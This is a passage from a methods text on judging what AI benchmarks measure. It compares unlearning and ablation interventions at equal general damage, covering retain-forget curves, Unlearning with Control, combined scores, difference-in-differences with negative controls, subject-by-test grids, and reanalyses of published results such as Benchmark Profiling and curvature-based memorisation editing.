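The team can also save copies during training and treat the number of steps as the dose. Every copy is then one that training actually produced, but more steps don't always make a stronger dose. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers and eases off as they become unlikely. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with NPO to forget the Harry Potter books. Before this training, it scored 40.6 on questions about the books. At one setting, it scored 14.7 after five passes through the training data but 38.9 after ten.

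### Reading the curves

A retain-forget curve plots loss on the material to be kept against loss on the material to be removed as the intervention's strength varies. Benchmark scores can replace the losses. Yang and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, a chat model, include two contrasting cases: SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and FLAT, which trains the model to prefer substitute answers to the unwanted ones. The target is the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the control is MMLU, a broad exam. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

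| Method | Passes through the data | WMDP biology | MMLU | Biology drop | MMLU drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 63.70 | 58.10 | | |
| SimNPO | 1 | 54.05 | 56.11 | 9.65 | 1.99 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 27.10 | 47.37 | 36.60 | 10.73 |
| FLAT | 1 | 63.55 | 58.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| FLAT | 2 | 25.61 | 27.16 | 38.09 | 30.94 |

With SimNPO, the target score has dropped nearly five times as far as the control score after one pass, and its drop is still much larger after two. With FLAT, the first pass has almost no effect, and after the second the model is close to guessing on both tests. There may be a useful dose between one and two passes, but finding it would require saving copies of the model during the second pass.

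The same method can produce differently shaped curves of target loss against general damage for different subjects. When Yang and colleagues applied SimNPO to cybersecurity, the first pass lowered the target score by 9.8 points and MMLU by 3.9. After two passes, the target score was down 18.5 points and MMLU was down 29.3. A single measurement could therefore have made the method look either selective or broadly damaging, depending on when it was taken.

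A steady fall in a benchmark score as the dose rises is weak evidence of a specific effect, because general damage would also cause it. If an intervention causes only general damage, a benchmark with a vulnerability of 3 still falls three times as fast as an average one, so their curves separate early. Thresholds can produce the same pattern. If the biology exam score starts to fall at a lower level of damage than the control benchmark score, only the exam score will have fallen at some doses.

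Researchers can check for this by drawing a second curve, on the same two benchmarks, for an intervention with no specific effect. Ilharco and colleagues did this with random vectors. As they raised λ, target accuracy fell before control accuracy for the task vectors but not for the random ones. A more easily damaged target task can't alone explain this difference, since both kinds of vector were tested on the same target and control tasks.

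In their results at the chosen λ, negating the task vectors lowered target accuracy by about 10, 12 and 18 points for every point lost on ImageNet in the three CLIP models, in order of model size. Random vectors lowered it by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. For the biology exam, the second curve should come from unlearning other subjects, which is a fairer control than random vectors.

### Unlearning with Control

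The most developed procedure for comparing interventions at equal damage comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They wanted to rank unlearning methods but kept finding that one removed more while another preserved more. Their procedure, Unlearning with Control, first equalises preservation across methods and then compares removal.

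They measure both with extraction strength. The experimenter gives the model a question and the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the correct answer, and looks for the shortest opening after which the model completes the rest exactly. In a simplified form:

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens needed) / (tokens in the answer)

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. If it can't complete the answer from any opening, the value is 0.

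Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength after testing five measures against four kinds of attack: prompts that press the model to answer, a decoder trained to read its internal activity, brief retraining on the forgotten facts, and random changes to words in the answers. A good measure should rank the models similarly before and after an attack. Extraction strength did best overall, mainly because it held up better under retraining and decoding. This helps with the format path, since a model that merely refuses will often answer when pressed. But the measure requires exact wording, so a copy that knows a fact but garbles the sentence also scores low.

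The procedure then has four steps:

1. Unlearn the target material at full strength.
2. Mix the unlearned weights with the original ones, using a mixing weight α.
3. Find the largest α at which extraction strength on the material to be kept stays above a share τ of its original value.
4. Compare the mixed copies by their extraction strength on the target, where lower means more removal.

The third step takes little compute with a binary search, which tries α = 0.5, moves up if enough retention remains and down if not, and halves the interval each time. This relies on retention falling fairly smoothly as α rises, which it did in the cases that Wang and colleagues plotted. They prefer mixing to retuning each method because small changes in training settings often changed the results sharply.

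One of their tests used Llama-2-7B and targeted 5% of TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, with τ set to 0.90. The table gives extraction strength before and after calibration (the mixing step). The penalised version of gradient ascent also discourages changes on the material to be kept, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the target texts.

| Method | Kept material, full strength | Target, full strength | Kept material, calibrated | Target, calibrated |
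|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8277 | 0.7735 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7780 | 0.7033 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.1985 | 0.0000 | 0.7207 | 0.0953 |
| NPO | 0.4991 | 0.0891 | 0.7207 | 0.1104 |
| RMU | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7112 | 0.4034 |

At full strength, gradient ascent seemed to erase the target completely, but it also erased everything else. Once calibration had restored most of the material meant to be kept, extraction strength on the target returned to 91% of its original value. NPO looked slightly weaker at full strength, but after calibration its extraction strength on the target was only 14% of the original.

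Calibration equalised retention only roughly. The gradient ascent copy kept 94% of the original value and the NPO copy 87%, which is below the 90% that τ required, possibly because the published search returns the last α it tried even if that value failed the test. The extra damage gave NPO an advantage, but it probably doesn't explain NPO's lower target score. Wang and colleagues also calibrated gradient ascent at looser values of τ, and linear interpolation between those points gives it a target score of about 0.62 when retention is 0.72, still far above NPO's 0.11.

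The looser values of τ raise a more serious question:

| τ | Gradient ascent, kept | Gradient ascent, target | NPO, kept | NPO, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7645 | 0.7010 | 0.7210 | 0.1160 |
| 0.6 | 0.4725 | 0.1583 | 0.6437 | 0.2811 |
| 0.4 | 0.3456 | 0.1217 | 0.5378 | 0.1894 |

Wang and colleagues write that the ranking of methods does not change with τ, but in this model it does, since gradient ascent removes more than NPO at τ = 0.6 and 0.4. Retention is far from equal in those two rows, so they don't show which method is better. The NPO rows may also come from different training runs, because NPO's target score is lower at a retention of 0.72 than at 0.64, which a single smooth mixing series shouldn't produce.

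When gradient ascent has reduced retention to 57% of its original level, the target score has fallen to 20% of its original level. Gradient ascent therefore becomes selective, but only after heavy damage, and a comparison at a single value of τ would miss this.

The advantage of NPO also depends on the task. When the target was 1% of the material instead of 5%, calibrated gradient ascent did better, with a target score of 0.13 against 0.25 for NPO at similar retention. In the 5% test, unlearning looked weaker for both methods when the questions were paraphrased. The original model scored 0.41 on the paraphrased target questions, the NPO copy 0.28 and the gradient ascent copy 0.48, higher than before unlearning. A model can evidently lose the exact wording of an answer and still keep the fact, which matters because exams usually ask for the fact in other words.

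To use this procedure on a benchmark, the biology team would keep the unlearning method fixed and vary the subject being unlearned. It would mix the biology copy and each off-target copy back to the same general damage, then compare their exam scores. It would also have to repeat the manipulation check on the mixed biology copy, because mixing also restores biology knowledge. A copy like the calibrated gradient ascent model would still know most of its biology, so a passing score would be no evidence of what the exam measures.

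### Scores that combine the two losses

Many researchers prefer to summarise removal and damage in one number. The simplest is a ratio:

R = (drop on the target) / (drop on the control)

The ratio of the exam drop to the control drop is unreliable when the control drop is small, which is when the intervention is most useful. Suppose the exam score falls by 10 points and the control score by 0.5, so the ratio is 20. If the control drop has a standard error of 1 point, a true drop of 1.5 points is within one standard error and would make the ratio about 7. So is a rise of 0.5 points, which would make it −20. The data don't rule out a control drop of zero, so they set no upper limit on the ratio.

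The Zephyr results show that the ratio can also be higher for a method that removed almost nothing than for one that worked. FLAT after one pass removed essentially none of the measurable biology, yet its ratio is 0.15 to 0.04, or 3.8, compared with 3.4 for SimNPO after two passes, which removed nearly all of it. The ratio works better when the control drop is many times its error, as it was for CLIP on ImageNet's very large test set.

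Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, avoid division by using a weighted difference:

U = −0.5 × S_f + 0.5 × S_r

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the target benchmark, and S_r is the average percentage change on the general benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU and TriviaQA (a set of factual questions). They used U to choose training settings and to compare sets of texts for unlearning, including texts written by another language model.

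The equal weights allow heavy damage to pass as success. Two of their results for biosecurity unlearning in a Mistral model illustrate this:

| Unlearning method and texts | Target change (S_f) | General change (S_r) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, texts filtered from web data | −54.7% | −24.8% | 14.9 |
| RMU, facts generated from a keyword | −32.3% | −4.8% | 13.7 |

The first copy ranks higher even though its general performance, measured by MMLU accuracy, fell from 59.6% to 33.9%, not far above guessing. The ranking is also sensitive to the weights, and would reverse at 0.47 for the target and 0.53 for general performance. Someone who mainly wants to remove dangerous knowledge might reasonably accept that loss of general performance. But the first copy is clearly worse for supporting a claim about what a benchmark measures, since a general loss of that size could account for much of the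 target drop.

Yang and colleagues use a plain difference, in percentage points:

ΔO = (drop on the target) − (drop on MMLU)

They also ran RMU without the part that protects other knowledge, which left the model near 25%, the guessing level, on every test. The score comparing the target test with MMLU should then be equally bad whatever the target was, but it was +5.3 for biology and −13.2 for cybersecurity. When both tests fall to the guessing level, the score depends almost entirely on the original model's results, which were higher than its MMLU result on biology and lower on cybersecurity.

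Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiply the two parts instead. Their score, S-Unlearning, first corrects general accuracy R for guessing:

R̄ = (R − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), limited to values from 0 to 1

S-Unlearning = Ū × R̄

Ū is the amount of unlearning on a scale from 0 to 1, also corrected for guessing when the target is a multiple-choice test. If general accuracy falls to 25%, R̄ is 0, which makes the whole score 0. This improves on the differences because a ruined model can no longer look successful.

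But the product measures a model's state, so it doesn't show how much the intervention changed the model. On WMDP, the four unedited models already score between 0.27 and 0.30. When Atil and colleagues applied the score to toxic language, an unedited Qwen model scored 0.43, the same as a Llama model after their best unlearning. Subtracting the starting score would at least show that the Llama model had gained only 0.09, from 0.34.

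The two parts are also interchangeable in the product. A copy that has forgotten nearly everything about the target but is badly damaged (Ū = 0.9, R̄ = 0.5) scores 0.45, the same as a copy that has forgotten half and is almost intact (Ū = 0.5, R̄ = 0.9).

These scores can help a developer choose among hundreds of training settings. For an argument about a benchmark, the drop in target performance at a stated level of general damage is more informative, preferably reported at several levels and alongside the same figures for control interventions.

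### Errors in matching

An equal-damage comparison needs a precise measure of damage. If the exam has a vulnerability of 3, a 1-point error in matching the damage becomes a 3-point error on the exam, as large as the whole specific effect in the earlier example. With 10,000 control questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Asking both copies the same questions usually gives a smaller standard error for the difference between their scores than using separate questions would, but a control benchmark of a few hundred questions is probably still too small.

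Testing many doses also makes it more likely that one will show a large effect by chance. A team that tries ten doses and reports the one with the widest gap between biology and history unlearning will tend to exaggerate the specific effect. It can avoid this by fixing the level of damage in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with τ. Or it can find the widest gap for every control run in the same way and apply the rank test to those gaps.

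### Whether mixing changes the kind of intervention

A copy mixed at α = 0.3 differs from the copy that training would have produced 30% of the way through, because training usually follows a curved path through the weights, while mixing follows a straight line from start to finish. The difference could be large with gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues found that extraction strength on the target soon reached 0 while the training objective kept changing the weights, so the later steps could only add damage. Mixing scales down the early, useful changes along with the later, harmful ones.

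Their tests of the penalised version of gradient ascent show how much this matters. They stopped training after one to four passes and calibrated each copy with the same τ:

| Passes before calibration | Kept material | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7418 | 0.5809 |
| 2 | 0.7928 | 0.0231 |
| 3 | 0.7496 | 0.0053 |
| 4 | 0.7401 | 0.0053 |

The two-pass copy kept more of the other material than the one-pass copy and lost far more of the target. The calibrated result therefore depends on training length as well as method, and mixing doesn't remove that dependence.

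Defenders of mixing can reply that a mixed copy is still a real model with real scores. If it has lost its biology knowledge and does worse on the exam than control copies with equal damage, the team has evidence of a specific effect, whether or not training would have produced that copy. This seems right for a claim about an exam, but it is less convincing for a claim about how selective an unlearning method is. For that claim, the team should vary both training length and mixing weight and check that the conclusion holds.

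### Damage that the control benchmark misses

Matching makes two copies equal only on the benchmark used for matching. Wang and colleagues measured retention with questions about other invented authors, and two copies that answer those questions equally well may still differ in how well they do arithmetic or follow a long question.

Zhu and colleagues report a striking case. They used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a Mistral model, once with texts from a scraped collection called CTFTime and once with synthetic textbook chapters. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, over the three best settings for each:

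| Unlearning texts | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5 | 59.6 | 50.2 |
| CTFTime | 27.0 | 59.7 | 4.5 |
| Synthetic textbook | 24.4 | 59.7 | 48.7 |

Neither intervention lowered the model's MMLU score, so the two are matched on that benchmark. But the first destroyed the model's ability to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the second barely reduced it. A team that matched the interventions on MMLU and then tested the model on an exam with worked calculations would mistake this damage for a specific effect. Answer format may partly explain why the results differ between benchmarks, since MMLU only requires a choice among four options and GSM8K requires a written solution.

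General damage is better thought of as several quantities, such as lost arithmetic, reading and fluency, each with its own effect on the exam. A team can match on several control benchmarks at once, provided that some share the exam's length, format and style of reasoning. Exact matches on all of them will be rare, because the team has only one dose to adjust. The team would instead match on the average, then check whether the largest remaining mismatch could plausibly produce the difference on the exam.

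## Comparing the drop across families of benchmarks

Once the biology team has tested its copies on several control benchmarks, it can also compare how far the scores fell on each one, without adjusting the doses. If unlearning biology lowers the score on the biology exam by 12 points but lowers the score on a law exam of the same length and format by only 3, the team has to explain the other 9 points by something that applies to biology and not to law.

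The main argument for this design is that a claim about a construct predicts a pattern of results across many benchmarks. If the exam measures biology knowledge, unlearning biology should lower scores on it and on other biology tests, including ones with open-ended answers, while leaving law and history scores roughly unchanged. Unlearning history should lower history scores but not biology scores.

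A single drop tests only the first of these predictions. General damage would also cause that drop, but it can't easily produce the rest of the pattern. If interventions had no specific effects, each one would lower all the benchmarks in the same proportions. For example, if unlearning history lowered the biology exam score by three times as many points as the law exam score, unlearning biology would do the same. The evidence for a specific effect is therefore an interaction, meaning that the relative size of the drops depends on which subject the model unlearned.

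The design is also fairly cheap, since an extra benchmark takes only testing time, while an extra control intervention usually takes a training run.

### Difference-in-differences

Let *t* be the targeted intervention, *j* the target benchmark and *k* the control benchmark. Leaving out chance error, the drop equation gives:

D_tj = s_tj + g_t × v_j

D_tk = s_tk + g_t × v_k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

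D_tj − D_tk = s_tj − s_tk + g_t × (v_j − v_k)

This is the simplest difference-in-differences, because each drop is already a difference between two scores. It equals the specific effect s_tj if the benchmarks are equally vulnerable (v_j = v_k) and the intervention has no specific effect on the control benchmark (s_tk = 0).

In the earlier example, the biology score fell by 12 points, of which 3 were a specific effect and 9 came from 3 units of general damage at a vulnerability of 3. If the first assumption fails because the law exam has a vulnerability of 1, the law score falls by 3 points. The subtraction then estimates the specific effect at 9 points, three times its true size.

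A control intervention *c*, such as unlearning history, can reduce this error. The team compares the gap between the two exams after each intervention:

(D_tj − D_tk) − (D_cj − D_ck) = s_tj + (g_t − g_c) × (v_j − v_k)

This assumes that *c* has no specific effect on either exam and that *t* has none on the law exam. The remaining error is now the difference in general damage between the interventions times the difference in vulnerability between the benchmarks, so it disappears if either difference is zero. Partly matching both also reduces it. If the history copy has 2 units of general damage, it loses 6 points on the biology exam and 2 on the law exam. The estimate is then (12 − 3) − (6 − 2) = 5, which is closer to the true 3.

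The team can also use the control intervention to estimate how much more vulnerable the biology exam is. Since D_cj = g_c × v_j and D_ck = g_c × v_k, dividing one by the other gives v_j / v_k. Multiplying the law exam's loss after biology unlearning by this ratio predicts what general damage alone should have cost the biology exam:

s_tj = D_tj − D_tk × (D_cj / D_ck)

In the example, this gives 12 − 3 × (6/2) = 3, the true value. The calculation does not require the damage or the vulnerabilities to be equal.

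| Estimate | Result in the example | Condition for zero error |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, one intervention | 9 | Equal vulnerability |
| Two benchmarks, two interventions | 5 | Equal vulnerability or equal damage |
| Adjusted for vulnerability | 3 | Same ratio of vulnerabilities under both interventions |

One weakness of the adjusted estimate is that it divides by D_ck, which may be small. If chance error made the history copy's loss on the law exam 1 point instead of 2, the estimate would be 12 − 3 × 6 = −6. A stronger control dose or an average over many control benchmarks makes the ratio steadier.

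The other weakness is that the method assumes the ratio is the same under both interventions. If history unlearning mostly harms reading and biology unlearning mostly harms arithmetic, the ratio between the two exams could be quite different under each.

### Negative control outcomes

Epidemiologists use much the same reasoning. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, formally described the negative control outcome, an outcome that the exposure cannot affect but that has the same sources of bias as the outcome under study.

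*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes research on flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people had fewer hospital stays and deaths during the flu season, but the association was almost the same before the season, when the vaccine could hardly have helped. This suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

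The biology team uses a law exam the way these researchers used the months before the flu season. The control intervention also corresponds to a negative control exposure, which has no direct effect on the outcome under study. The bias in the flu example comes from people's health before the vaccine, whereas general damage is a side effect of the intervention itself. The algebra is still the same because the target and the control share an unwanted component in both cases.

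Economists usually call the equal-vulnerability assumption parallel trends, meaning that the treated and untreated groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. For the biology team, scores on the two exams would have fallen equally if the copy had suffered the general damage but kept its biology. *On Negative Outcome Control of Unobserved Confounding as a Generalization of Difference-in-Differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) connects the two traditions by treating the outcome before exposure as a negative control outcome.

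*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, distinguishes detecting a bias from correcting it. A drop on the law exam is enough to detect damage outside biology. To correct for that damage, the team also has to know how the law exam's loss translates into points on the biology exam, which is why the vulnerabilities matter. *Difference-in-differences with negative controls* (Gregori, 2025) proposes an estimator that uses a pair of negative controls when parallel trends fail. The vulnerability-adjusted estimate is similar in that it also uses two controls, an intervention and a benchmark.

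### Choosing control benchmarks

It is hard to choose a control benchmark that satisfies both assumptions. A chemistry exam probably resembles the biology exam in vocabulary, style and difficulty, so damage to the model should affect both scores similarly, but some of the chemistry questions may require biology. A French grammar test requires no biology, but damage could easily affect its scores differently.

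Overlap in content makes the specific effect look too small. If a tenth of the chemistry questions needed biology as much as the biology exam does, the chemistry score would drop by a tenth of the specific effect, and the subtraction would understate the effect by a tenth. Unequal vulnerability can bias the estimate in either direction and by much more, so a little overlap is worth accepting in exchange for a closer match in format and difficulty.

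Ilharco and colleagues tested how much overlap mattered in their image experiments. Negating task vectors worked least well for Cars, a set of car models, and SUN397, a set of scenes. Both resemble parts of ImageNet, the control benchmark, so the interventions might have been damaging the control as well as the target. They removed wheeled vehicles from ImageNet for the first comparison, and structures and geological formations for the second. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest CLIP model, with the drops in brackets:

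| Target task | Control benchmark | Target accuracy after negation | Control accuracy after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | All of ImageNet | 32.0 (45.8) | 72.4 (3.1) |
| Cars | Without wheeled vehicles | 32.0 (45.8) | 72.5 (3.0) |
| SUN397 | All of ImageNet | 50.8 (17.5) | 72.6 (2.9) |
| SUN397 | Without similar scenes | 48.1 (20.2) | 72.4 (3.7) |

For Cars, removing the overlap changed almost nothing. For SUN397, the difference between the target and control drops rose from 14.6 to 16.5 points.

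The control drop is a poor measure of overlap here because Ilharco and colleagues used control accuracy to choose the strength of each edit. If an edit had heavily damaged the overlapping classes, removing those classes from the control benchmark would have allowed a stronger edit and a larger target drop. This may have happened on a small scale with SUN397. The same kind of overlap could affect a narrower control benchmark more than it affects ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

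The team can sometimes avoid the problem by using two versions of the same question. The closed-book version asks for a fact, and the open-book version also supplies a passage that contains it. The subject and wording stay the same, and the main difference is whether the model has to remember the fact. The open-book prompt is longer, so damage to the model's reading ability may still affect it more.

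### A grid of subjects and tests

The team can unlearn each of *n* subjects in a separate copy of the model and test every copy on all *n* subjects, instead of choosing one control benchmark. One proposal uses *n* textbooks and *n* exams, and a variant uses the 57 subjects of MMLU. Ideally, each copy's score falls to guessing level on the subject it unlearned and stays unchanged on the others.

The grid helps with the problem of too many unknowns in the drop equation. If specific effects occur only on the diagonal, the other 90 cells of a 10-by-10 grid contain just general damage and chance error. The team can use those cells to estimate ten levels of damage and ten vulnerabilities, or 19 free quantities once the unit is fixed. It can then predict what each diagonal cell would be without a specific effect. It should leave out of the fit any cells for neighbouring subjects, such as biology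 and medicine, because these probably contain specific effects too.

A rougher method subtracts the row and column averages and adds back the average of the whole grid:

remainder = D_ij − row mean − column mean + grand mean

This removes average differences between interventions and between benchmarks. It leaves an error of (g_i − mean g) × (v_j − mean v), the same kind of product as before. It also removes part of any real effect. In a 10-by-10 grid, an effect confined to one cell keeps 81% of its size.

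The team can also test the grid by comparing the diagonal's total with the total for every other way of pairing subjects with exams. Each pairing uses every row and column once, so average differences between rows or columns cancel out. Four subjects give 24 pairings, including the diagonal, so if the diagonal has the largest total, p = 1/24, or about 0.04.

A full MMLU grid would need 57 unlearning runs and 3,249 test scores. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score of 60% on one of them would have a standard error of about 5 points. Fewer, broader subjects would probably work better.

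### Benchmark Profiling

The closest published equivalent is by Kim and colleagues, who ablated ten abilities and tested each altered model on ten benchmarks to find out which abilities each benchmark requires. The rows of their grid are abilities such as deductive reasoning, commonsense and long-term knowledge, and the columns are existing benchmarks, so the two do not naturally pair off along a diagonal.

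The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini model writes 2,000 four-option questions for each ability.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on one ability's questions to obtain gradients, and then discard that copy.
3. They score each weight by the size of its gradient times its value, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
4. They set the highest-scoring 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero in the original model and run the benchmarks.

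They chose 1.024% after trying values from 0.001% to 4.096%, as the smallest share that gave a clear signal. The result for each pair is the Ability Impact Score (AIS):

AIS = (original score − ablated score) / (original score − chance score)

The denominator is the original score minus the score expected from guessing. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 77.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options and a chance score of 20%, so the denominator is 57.1 points. An AIS of 0.0256 therefore means a loss of 0.0256 × 57.1, or about 1.5 points.

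If the benchmark labels are right and the ablations are specific, the ablation that matches a benchmark's label should have an unusually large effect on that benchmark. But the commonsense ablation ties for the smallest effect of all ten on CommonsenseQA, 0.0256 against an average of 0.0425. On GSM8K, the quantitative ablation has an AIS of 0.060, below the average of 0.068, while ablating long-term knowledge has the largest effect, 0.091.

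The next table extends this to six benchmarks whose labels indicate one of the ten abilities. The remainders are what is left after subtracting the row and column means. HumanEval, a set of coding problems, has only 164 items and by far the largest scores, so it strongly affects the row means. The last column excludes it.

| Benchmark | Matching ability | AIS | Column mean | Remainder | Remainder without HumanEval |
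|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.068 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | 0.042 | −0.024 | −0.016 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 0.034 | 0.032 | −0.006 | +0.002 |
| Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 0.045 | +0.036 | +0.022 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 0.013 | +0.019 | +0.004 |
| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 0.070 | +0.009 | +0.016 |

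Only Logical Deduction, a set of ordering puzzles from the BIG-bench collection, shows a clear positive remainder in both columns. Even on that benchmark, quantitative reasoning has a slightly larger remainder when HumanEval is left out (+0.026 against +0.022). Leaving out HumanEval shrinks the remainder for LogiQA from +0.019 to +0.004. The six remainders in the last column average only +0.003, compared with a typical size of about 0.014 across the grid. The labels therefore barely predict which ablation hurts which benchmark.

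Differences in overall damage between the ablations are unlikely to be hiding the expected pattern. Without HumanEval, the ten ablations have very similar average effects, from 0.043 to 0.050, so each is a reasonable control for the others. Differences between benchmarks account for about 83% of the variation in the remaining table, and average differences between ablations account for less than 1%. The other 17% is interaction between ablation and benchmark, which includes chance error.

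Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels are too simple. GSM8K problems are written in words, so understanding relationships between people and objects may matter as much as calculating. Most benchmarks probably need several abilities. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their own questions test the intended abilities, since ten volunteers matched sample questions to the right ability 92.2% of the time.

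However, this check covered only the questions, not the weights that the gradients picked out. All ten sets are multiple-choice questions from the same model, so the gradients may largely identify weights needed to read and answer such questions. Ablating those weights would lower scores on many benchmarks without removing the named ability. The results would look much the same as if the ablations had worked and the labels were wrong.

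A random ablation control would help to separate these explanations, as would a manipulation check that tests every ablated model on all ten sets of diagnostic questions. Kim and colleagues report neither. If the quantitative ablation hurt the quantitative questions more than the other nine sets but left GSM8K no worse than average, that would be real evidence against the benchmark's label. If it hurt all ten sets equally, the problem would be the ablation. The manipulation check would take little extra work, because the ablated models and the 20,000 questions already exist.

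Kim and colleagues do offer some evidence from comparing models. After rescaling, the profiles of Llama, Mistral and Qwen have a similarity between 0.53 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. They treat values above 0.5 as broad agreement, but under their printed formula, two unrelated profiles of ten evenly spread scores would typically have a similarity of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 by chance. Shuffled profiles would give a better baseline than 0.5.

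The published numbers also conflict. Kim and colleagues give raw accuracies for two of the MLP ablations, and applying their formula to these doesn't reproduce their AIS values:

| Ablation and benchmark | AIS from the accuracies | AIS as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual recall, GSM8K | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Quantitative reasoning, GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Contextual recall, NQ-Open | 0.328 | 0.088 |
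| Quantitative reasoning, NQ-Open | 0.241 | 0.070 |

Contextual recall has the larger effect on both benchmarks in either version. But the NQ-Open values differ between versions by a factor of more than three, so the remainders for that benchmark deserve little trust until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Recall, arithmetic and reasoning after one edit

A second case gives a much clearer pattern. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to stop it reciting memorised passages, then tested which other abilities the edit had damaged.

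Their edit uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises as a weight moves away from its current value. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and used the activations and gradients to split its MLP weights into components, ranked by average curvature. Then they removed the low-curvature components from three layers. The idea is that many texts share the high-curvature components, while each memorised passage relies on its own directions, which barely affect the loss on average.

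They compared this with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which weights to switch off by raising the loss on memorised text and keeping it low on other text. The original model recited 99.9% of the memorised test passages exactly. The curvature edit reduced this to 3.4% and BalancedSubnet to 6.0%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 and 23.6, so by that measure the two did similar general damage. The table gives drops in percentage points:

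| Benchmark | What it mainly requires | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Recall of facts | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic in word problems | 22.8 | 6.5 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Finding facts in a passage | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA, fact supplied | Using a supplied fact | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed, mostly reasoning | 2.4 | 3.6 |

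TriviaQA allows the open-book and closed-book comparison described above. With BalancedSubnet as the control intervention, the difference-in-differences is (13.2 − 4.0) − (1.4 − 5.2), or 13.0 points. Adjusting for vulnerability gives 13.2 − 4.0 × (1.4/5.2), or 12.1. BalancedSubnet also targets memorised text, so it may have a small specific effect on recall. If it does, both estimates are too low. This is strong evidence that closed-book TriviaQA depends on something that the open-book version doesn't.

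The drop on mathematics is specific too. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the curvature edit lowered the mathematics score by 7.6 points and the other thirteen subjects by an average of 2.2. The computer science score rose by 0.2 points, although its questions have the same format as the mathematics ones. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

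Losing arithmetic can evidently lower GSM8K scores sharply, at least in OLMo-2. The weak GSM8K result in Benchmark Profiling therefore seems more likely to come from the quantitative ablation missing much of what Llama uses for arithmetic than from GSM8K barely requiring arithmetic.

Two of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show how much the choice of estimate can matter. Object counting lost more points than multistep arithmetic under the curvature edit, but it also lost many points under BalancedSubnet. The control benchmark is the average of the other 25 tasks, which fell by 1.0 point under the curvature edit and 3.2 under BalancedSubnet.

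| | Object counting | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after the curvature edit | 22.8 | 17.6 |
| Drop after BalancedSubnet | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Curvature drop minus BalancedSubnet drop | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Difference-in-differences | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Adjusted for vulnerability | 17.4 | 17.0 |

For arithmetic, all three estimates fall between about 16 and 18 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the method. For object counting, they range from 6 to 17 points. The first row of estimates assumes equal general damage, as the perplexities suggest. The vulnerability adjustment uses the other 25 tasks, on which BalancedSubnet did about three times as much damage.

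The damage probably also differed in kind. BalancedSubnet reduced the word sorting score from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left it unchanged. The model edited with BalancedSubnet sometimes repeated the word "measure", even after ordinary prompts, and Merullo and colleagues showed no such repetition in the curvature-edited model. A single vulnerability value for each task can't describe both kinds of damage. A better control would be another curvature-based edit that removed components unrelated to memorised text.

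### Sampling error, paired questions and repeated runs

A difference-in-differences combines several scores, and each adds chance error. Asking the original and altered models the same questions reduces it, because the team can ignore questions that both get right or both get wrong. If the altered copy loses some answers that were right before and gains others that were wrong, the standard error of the drop on *n* questions is approximately:

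√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n) / n

Suppose the biology copy loses 80 answers on the 500-question exam and gains 20. The drop is 12 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The standard error would be 3.0 if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. If the law exam's drop also has a standard error of 1.9, the standard error of the difference between the two drops is about 2.7 (√(1.9² + 1.9²)). A difference of 9 points would still be clear, but a difference of 3 points would not.

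Others can make this calculation only if researchers publish how many correct answers were lost and gained. After the curvature edit, accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or from 191 to 203 correct answers out of 250. A sign test would give p = 0.0005 if the edited model gained 12 correct answers and lost none, but about 0.2 if it gained 42 and lost 30. Merullo and colleagues list only the accuracies, so it is unclear whether the edit improved this kind of reasoning.

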